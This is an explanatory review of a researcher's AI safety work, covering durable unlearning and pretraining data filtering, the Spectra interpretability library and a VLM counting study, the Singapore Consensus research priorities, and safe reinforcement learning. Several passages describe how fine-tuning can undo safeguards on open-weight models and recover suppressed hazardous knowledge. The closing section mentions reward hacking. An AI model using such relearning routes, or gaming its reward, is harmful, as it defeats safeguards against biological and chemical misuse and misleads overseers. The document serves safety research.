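Since January 2025, the evidence has changed most on durable unlearning, which the Singapore Consensus also calls for. Lee and colleagues first showed why a model's behaviour can't establish whether it has durably unlearned something. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on both Korean and English text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster, which showed that it had retained something its outputs didn't reveal.

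But a new network with random initial parameters, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. This suggested a remedy in which developers apply an ordinary unlearning method and then train a new network on the unlearned model's outputs, a process called *distillation*. The new network learns the abilities that the old one still shows, but not the hidden ones.

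Training a new network is costly, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the unlearned model's parameters, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to replace. Distillation then restores the damaged model's useful abilities. A larger α makes the removal more durable, but distillation then takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much compute. Developers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

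Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. On a 2-billion-parameter model and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the method again made removal more durable, but general knowledge scores fell by an average of 4.88 per cent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training did.

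The best evidence that knowledge can be kept out of a model durably comes from removing the material before training. O'Brien and colleagues, including three of Ong's co-authors on the unlearning paper, filtered out text related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. Their stronger filter removed about 8 to 9 per cent of documents. The filtered models still did poorly on the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This resistance was more than ten times as durable as that of existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

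Filtering training data isn't unlearning and can't help with a model that already exists. But it shows that a model can lack a dangerous body of knowledge and remain generally useful, which weakens any claim that dangerous knowledge and general usefulness are inseparable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. This is close to the distinction Barez and colleagues drew, and hazardous facts fall on the easier side of it.

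No combination of defences in the study withstood every attack. The filtered models could also still use the missing information when someone supplied it, but a company that controls access to its model could take advantage of this weakness. It could give trusted users a model connected to a library of dual-use documents and give everyone else the same model without the library. That would partly solve the problem of defenders needing the knowledge.

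Other researchers train models so that specific knowledge can be removed later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) directs what a model learns from biology articles into designated parameters, which developers can then remove. Unlabelled biology articles also mostly changed those parameters, so the method coped better than data filtering when some labels were wrong. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models made of many specialist subnetworks, moving hazardous knowledge into subnetworks that developers can remove. Barez and colleagues had described the problem that motivates this work: ordinary unlearning alters parameters that the model also needs for general abilities, and later training can undo the change.

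Removing knowledge from a model may also be too narrow a goal. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026 and considers assistants that search documents, keep notes and share information with other systems. Suppose such an assistant's model unlearns a patient's diagnosis, but a summary of an old conversation still contains it. The assistant can read the summary and repeat the diagnosis, or save it somewhere else. A test of the model alone would not detect this.

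## 2025 and 2026: the Spectra library and the Singapore research priorities

Ong's next interpretability paper, *Spectra* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), mainly describes a software library for experiments on the internal workings of VLMs. It also contains a small study of how a VLM counts, which follows up an oddity in the 2024 VLM paper. Neo, Zheng and colleagues presented the library in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Ong is the last of the four authors, a place senior researchers often take, but the paper has no statement of who did what.

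### Finding the right token

Finding the vector for a word is easy in a text-only model because the tokens are in the same order as the text. Researchers have long had a good library for such models, TransformerLens. In a VLM, the position of the token for a dog's ear depends on how that model crops the picture, how big its patches are and what its adapter does with them. The adapter in Qwen's models merges each group of four vectors from the image encoder into one visual token, while LLaVA 1.5 keeps all 576. Qwen2.5-VL puts an unbroken run of visual tokens between two markers. SmolVLM, a family of small VLMs, has extra markers among the visual tokens.

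Mistakes here are easy to make and hard to notice. Take a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high, with a small object 410 pixels from the left and 110 from the top. LLaVA 1.5 in effect crops 80 pixels from each side to make a square, shrinks the square to 336 pixels across and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. The object's new coordinates are:

x = (410 − 80) × 0.7 = 231

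y = 110 × 0.7 = 77

Dividing both by 14 puts the object in column 16 and row 5, counting from zero, so its visual token is number 5 × 24 + 16 = 136. An experimenter who forgot the crop and laid the grid over the whole photograph would get 135, the adjacent patch, and the program would ablate it without reporting an error.

Spectra does this arithmetic for the models it supports. It crops the picture as the model does, converts the outlines of objects to the new coordinates and finds the positions of the visual tokens. It can also draw the grid of tokens over the picture so a researcher can check the match by eye. The conversion assumes a single crop and a single change of scale, so Spectra can't yet handle VLMs that cut a large picture into several tiles and process each one separately.

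### Recording and changing activations

Older tools for VLMs mostly let researchers observe a model. According to Neo and colleagues, the 2025 library VLM-Lens can save residual stream activations but can't change them, which rules out ablation, attention knockout and activation patching. NNsight, a more general library, can in principle change any network's activations, but users have had trouble applying it to VLMs.

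Spectra does both jobs with *hooks*, which are small functions that run whenever the model reaches a chosen point in its computation. Each point has a name, such as `lm.blocks.12.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream as it leaves block 12 of the language model. The command `run_with_cache` saves the activations at the named points, while `run_with_hooks` passes them to the researcher's own function, which can replace them before the model continues.

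To patch activations from one picture into another, a researcher runs the model on the first picture with `run_with_cache`, then on the second with a hook that overwrites chosen positions with the saved vectors. Neo and colleagues' example, which swaps the bottom row of visual tokens between two pictures, takes 22 lines of code with Spectra and 50 without it. The same names work for Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA 1.5 and SmolVLM because the library has separate code to locate each family's layers. Supporting another family requires writing that code for it.

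The team's tests compare the saved activations with those from the underlying software, Hugging Face's Transformers, running by itself. They also check that every hook is removed after a run, even one that crashes, because a leftover hook would alter later experiments.

Most Spectra operations added little time. LLaVA 1.5 took 24.0 seconds on 300 pictures without hooks, 24.6 seconds when Spectra saved the residual stream, and about 25.5 seconds when it changed ten visual tokens in every layer. Changing the outputs of individual attention heads was much slower, at 41.4 seconds.

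Spectra's main limitation is that it has hooks only in the language model. The 2024 experiments left open whether CLIP spreads information about an object into neighbouring patches. Answering that would require interventions in the image encoder, which Neo and colleagues plan to add.

### Numbers in the background

In the 2024 paper, the logit lens showed numbers at background positions in a picture of five green apples. This single example could have been a fluke. Neo and colleagues looked for the same thing in Qwen3-VL-8B, using 100 pictures from CountBench, a public counting test, each with two to nine objects to count. They asked the model how many objects there were, then used the logit lens to find the top-scoring token at every visual position in every layer.

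The model's answer appeared among the decoded visual tokens in 95 of the 100 pictures. In 79 of those it was also the most frequent number.

The 95 is weak evidence by itself, because with 36 layers and many visual tokens per picture, a small number could easily turn up somewhere by chance. The 79 is more convincing, because if each of the eight possible numbers were equally likely to be the most frequent, the answer would come first in only about 12 of the 95 pictures. Small numbers may be more common than large ones, both as answers and by chance, so a better baseline would compare each picture's numbers with the answer for a different picture. But that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 12 and 79.

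Neo and colleagues conclude that the *correct* count has usually appeared by then, but they measured agreement with the model's own answer and don't report how often that answer was right.

The model also seems to produce the numbers before the question can affect them. In the library's sample code, the picture comes before the text. If the counting study used the same order, the attention mask blocked information from the question from reaching the visual tokens, so the model would have produced the same numbers if the user had asked about the apples' colour.

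These positions are mostly not register tokens. There were about 11 register tokens and 31 positions with numbers per picture, and on average only 2.3 per cent of the register tokens were at such positions, or roughly one token in every four pictures.

### Why a readable number may not matter

The model does not seem to take its count from the numbers in the visual tokens when it answers. Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to every position with a number, in all layers, and only 4 of the 100 answers changed.

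A number that the logit lens can read affects the model's answer only if a later part of the model uses it. If no later part does, removing the number won't change the answer, even if the number accurately predicts it.

Neo and colleagues suggest that the count may also be available in other tokens. A second experiment gives this some support. They replaced the tokens at the number positions with zeros at the input to the language model and applied the logit lens to the remaining visual tokens. The average number of positions with numbers fell from 30.8 to 11.8.

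This is less of a reduction than it sounds, because by the paper's description the tally excludes the zeroed positions, and none of the remaining ones had shown a number before. The 11.8 positions are therefore new. When its usual positions were zeroed, the model produced numbers in others, which suggests that it computes the count from information spread over the picture. Neo and colleagues propose that the number positions are "scratchpad tokens" where the model works out the count.

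This experiment has weaknesses that the 2024 ablations did not. It used zeros instead of an average visual token and had no comparison with randomly chosen tokens, so the new numbers could be a side effect of the disruption. Neo and colleagues also report only what the logit lens showed afterwards, not whether the model's answers changed, which would have been more useful.

The experiment blocked only the final position from the number positions, so the count could still reach the answer through the words of the question, such as "how many children". Blocking those words from the number positions as well would test this. As with object recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B, the model may normally use the direct connection but still be able to answer without it.

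The background numbers may instead be an unused by-product, with the model working out the count from the objects' own tokens each time. The published experiments can't rule this out.

### Patching one pair of pictures

To see when the count moves from the picture to the text, Neo and colleagues used activation patching on two photographs, one of two children and one of seven. They ran the model on the picture of seven and, in one layer at a time, replaced some of its activations with those from the picture of two. They then checked how far the answer had moved from "7" towards "2", using the difference between the model's scores for the two numbers:

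D = score for "2" − score for "7"

On their scale, 0 means that patching had no effect and 1 means that the model fully switched to the other picture's answer. The usual formula for such a scale is:

effect = (D after patching − D for the picture of seven) / (D for the picture of two − D for the picture of seven)

Suppose D is −8 for the picture of seven, +8 for the picture of two and +4 after patching. The effect is then 12/16, or 0.75. (Neo and colleagues describe only a division by D for the unpatched run, but that would give 1 for no effect, so they presumably subtracted first.)

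Replacing all the visual tokens in the early layers switched the answer almost completely, and the effect declined from layer 15 onwards. Replacing all the text tokens showed the opposite pattern. The two curves crossed somewhere between layers 15 and 25.

The early result is almost guaranteed, because swapping every visual token before the text tokens have taken in anything about the picture amounts to swapping the picture. The decline is more useful. It shows that information about the count had moved out of the visual tokens by the later layers, but not what route it took. The text tokens apparently include the final position, so the curves would look the same whether the information passed through the question's words or went straight to the answer.

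Neo and colleagues also replaced only the last 16 or 32 visual tokens, which had almost no effect in any layer. They take this as a sign that the count is spread broadly over the picture. The result is good evidence that the last tokens don't hold a summary of the count, at least for this pair, but the count could still be concentrated elsewhere, such as on the children. Because all the results come from one pair of photographs, the layer numbers may not hold for other photographs.

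A more direct test would patch only the number positions. If copying the tokens that decode to "two" into the other run changed the answer to "2", those tokens would have a causal role. The paper doesn't report such a test.

### Two statements of research priorities

Ong has also served on AI safety committees. In April 2025 Singapore invited more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. Ong served on the eight-member Expert Planning Committee with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, thanked the members by name in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* for shaping the programme.

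The committee wrote a draft and revised it after several rounds of comments (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Singapore Consensus*). A second meeting followed in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a new edition in July. Ong sat on the new edition's 14-member Steering Committee. This time three lead writers, none of them Ong, were in charge of the text, and the committee's role is described as commenting on it.

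Neither edition identifies who wrote or argued for a given passage. Both aim to record what the participants broadly agreed on. Ong's membership shows that he was willing to put his name to the work as a whole, but he may not have endorsed every sentence.

The group became more doubtful about interpretability between the two editions. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that mechanistic interpretability methods "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". They hoped researchers could use these methods to find and alter a model's representations of harmful concepts such as deception, and to check whether unlearning had worked. Their test for the field was whether it could beat "black-box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

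A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether mechanistic interpretability has much "unique, practical value". They noted that some leading developers had begun to use it to supplement their alignment tests and to monitor models in operation, but they set the field's main goal as finding out whether new methods have any practical advantage over existing ones. In their passage on interpretability, they no longer mention checking unlearning, but they add a newer approach that studies models through their behaviour, as psychologists study people.

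The counting study illustrates this doubt. Qwen3-VL-8B immediately answers when asked how many children are in a picture. Finding the same number in its visual tokens takes more work and hasn't yet explained how the model arrived at it.

Verification, the subject closest to Ong's earlier career, also became less prominent. The 2025 edition has a separate section on AI that is "guaranteed" safe by design, covering three lines of research: turning parts of what a model has learned into verified code, building provably accurate models of an AI system's effects on the world, and assembling large systems from small verified parts. Song and colleagues described formal verification as giving a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions".

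In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reduced this to a paragraph, dropped the phrase about a 100 per cent guarantee, and described the methods as not yet common or practical for the most advanced systems. Their judgement hardly changed, though, since the 2025 edition had already accepted that nobody could give strong assurances about such systems with current methods.

Both editions name more modest targets for proof, such as code that an AI has written and the software that contains the AI. These are better suited to proof than the model is. For example, a programmer can state exactly the rule that an agent must never write to a file outside its own folder, and then try to prove that the containment software enforces it. The proof would assume that the operating system works as described, and it would not cover what the agent does inside the folder.

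The group's interest in unlearning grew. In 2025 the group gave it one line, in a list of ways to keep risky knowledge out of a model. In a separate passage, the group warned that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data could often undo the safeguards in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Bengio and colleagues estimated that by 2026 the best open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Companies can put filters around a model that runs on their own computers, but anyone who downloads a model can switch them off, and the developer cannot recall it. Bengio and colleagues therefore made it a priority to durably remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models and to test whether further training brings it back. They apply this to biological and chemical weapons, and ask for something similar for the ability to make fake nude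 images of real people.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the best existing unlearning methods resist only several hundred steps of training by someone trying to restore the knowledge. The models trained on filtered data, described in the previous section, resisted 10,000 steps, and the group rates filtering as the safeguard currently hardest to remove. They also accept that unlearning sacrifices some beneficial uses of the knowledge, as Ong's unlearning paper had argued, and they call for society to prepare for misuse because prevention will sometimes fail.

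Bengio and colleagues describe unlearning as a way to "suppress" a model's abilities. This is a lower standard than the one in Ong's unlearning paper, under which the model must no longer retain the knowledge. Suppression might be enough for a closed model, but the difference is crucial for an open one, because an attacker can recover suppressed knowledge with a little training.

The 2026 edition also has a summary of priorities for policymakers, arranged by type of risk. The summary lists unlearning under biological and chemical security and under open-weight models, but it does not include mechanistic interpretability or formal verification.

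### Ong's own statements

Ong appears to have said little in public about how useful interpretability is. The clearest quotation comes from a keynote at a symposium in Budapest, where he said that AI systems should be "not only intelligent, but also interpretable and accountable" (NTU, *Shaping the Future of Responsible AI*, 20 May 2025). The remark is uncontroversial and doesn't make clear whether he thinks mechanistic interpretability can achieve this.

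NTU's article, which promotes the university's own staff, also summarises a plan he outlined for AI safety research. The plan included mechanistic interpretability, machine unlearning, formal verification and automated searches for weaknesses. The summary shows that he considers all of these worth pursuing, but not which he would put first.

The keynote was mainly about safe reinforcement learning, on which Ong had technical results of his own to present. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Ong had lectured on the same subject at Peking University on 11 April 2025, and the abstract in PKU's *Reinforcement Learning and AI Safety* (2025) is more precise than the news report.

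The usual objective adds up the agent's rewards but gives less weight to later ones:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and γ is a number below 1. When γ is 0.9, a reward or penalty 50 steps away has about half a per cent of its full weight, so the agent has little reason to avoid a disaster that far ahead. Ong instead states the objective in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for describing what happens over time. A formula can require a robot never to enter the water and to keep returning to its charger for ever. Entering the water breaks the rule equally at step 5 and step 5,000. This logic is related to the one in his 2006 theorem about recursion schemes, but is less expressive.

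Standard learning algorithms need numerical rewards, so the formula has to be translated into rewards. Ong's abstract describes doing this with *reward machines*, which use a fixed number of internal states to record what has happened so far. A reward machine can, for instance, reward a robot for delivering a parcel only if it has already collected one. The main result is that any problem of this kind, or in a broader class called ω-regular objectives, can be converted into one of maximising the average reward over an endless run. The best behaviour for the new problem is also the best for the original.

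The agent can then approach that behaviour by approximately solving a series of standard discounted problems. According to the abstract, this settles an open question about whether agents can learn optimal behaviour for such objectives in the limit. A guarantee in the limit doesn't by itself establish how well the agent will perform after a given amount of training.

Ong recommends these objectives for their "greater comprehensibility and hence explainability". They make the goal easier to understand, since a person can read the formula and check what the agent is supposed to do. But if the agent is a neural network, its internal workings are as obscure as before. NTU's article presents the approach as an answer to reward hacking, where an agent finds an unintended way to earn its reward. A precise formula should help, although an agent can still satisfy a badly chosen one in ways nobody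 wanted.

On the dangers of AI more generally, the abstract promises only that he will end with "some general remarks about AI Safety".
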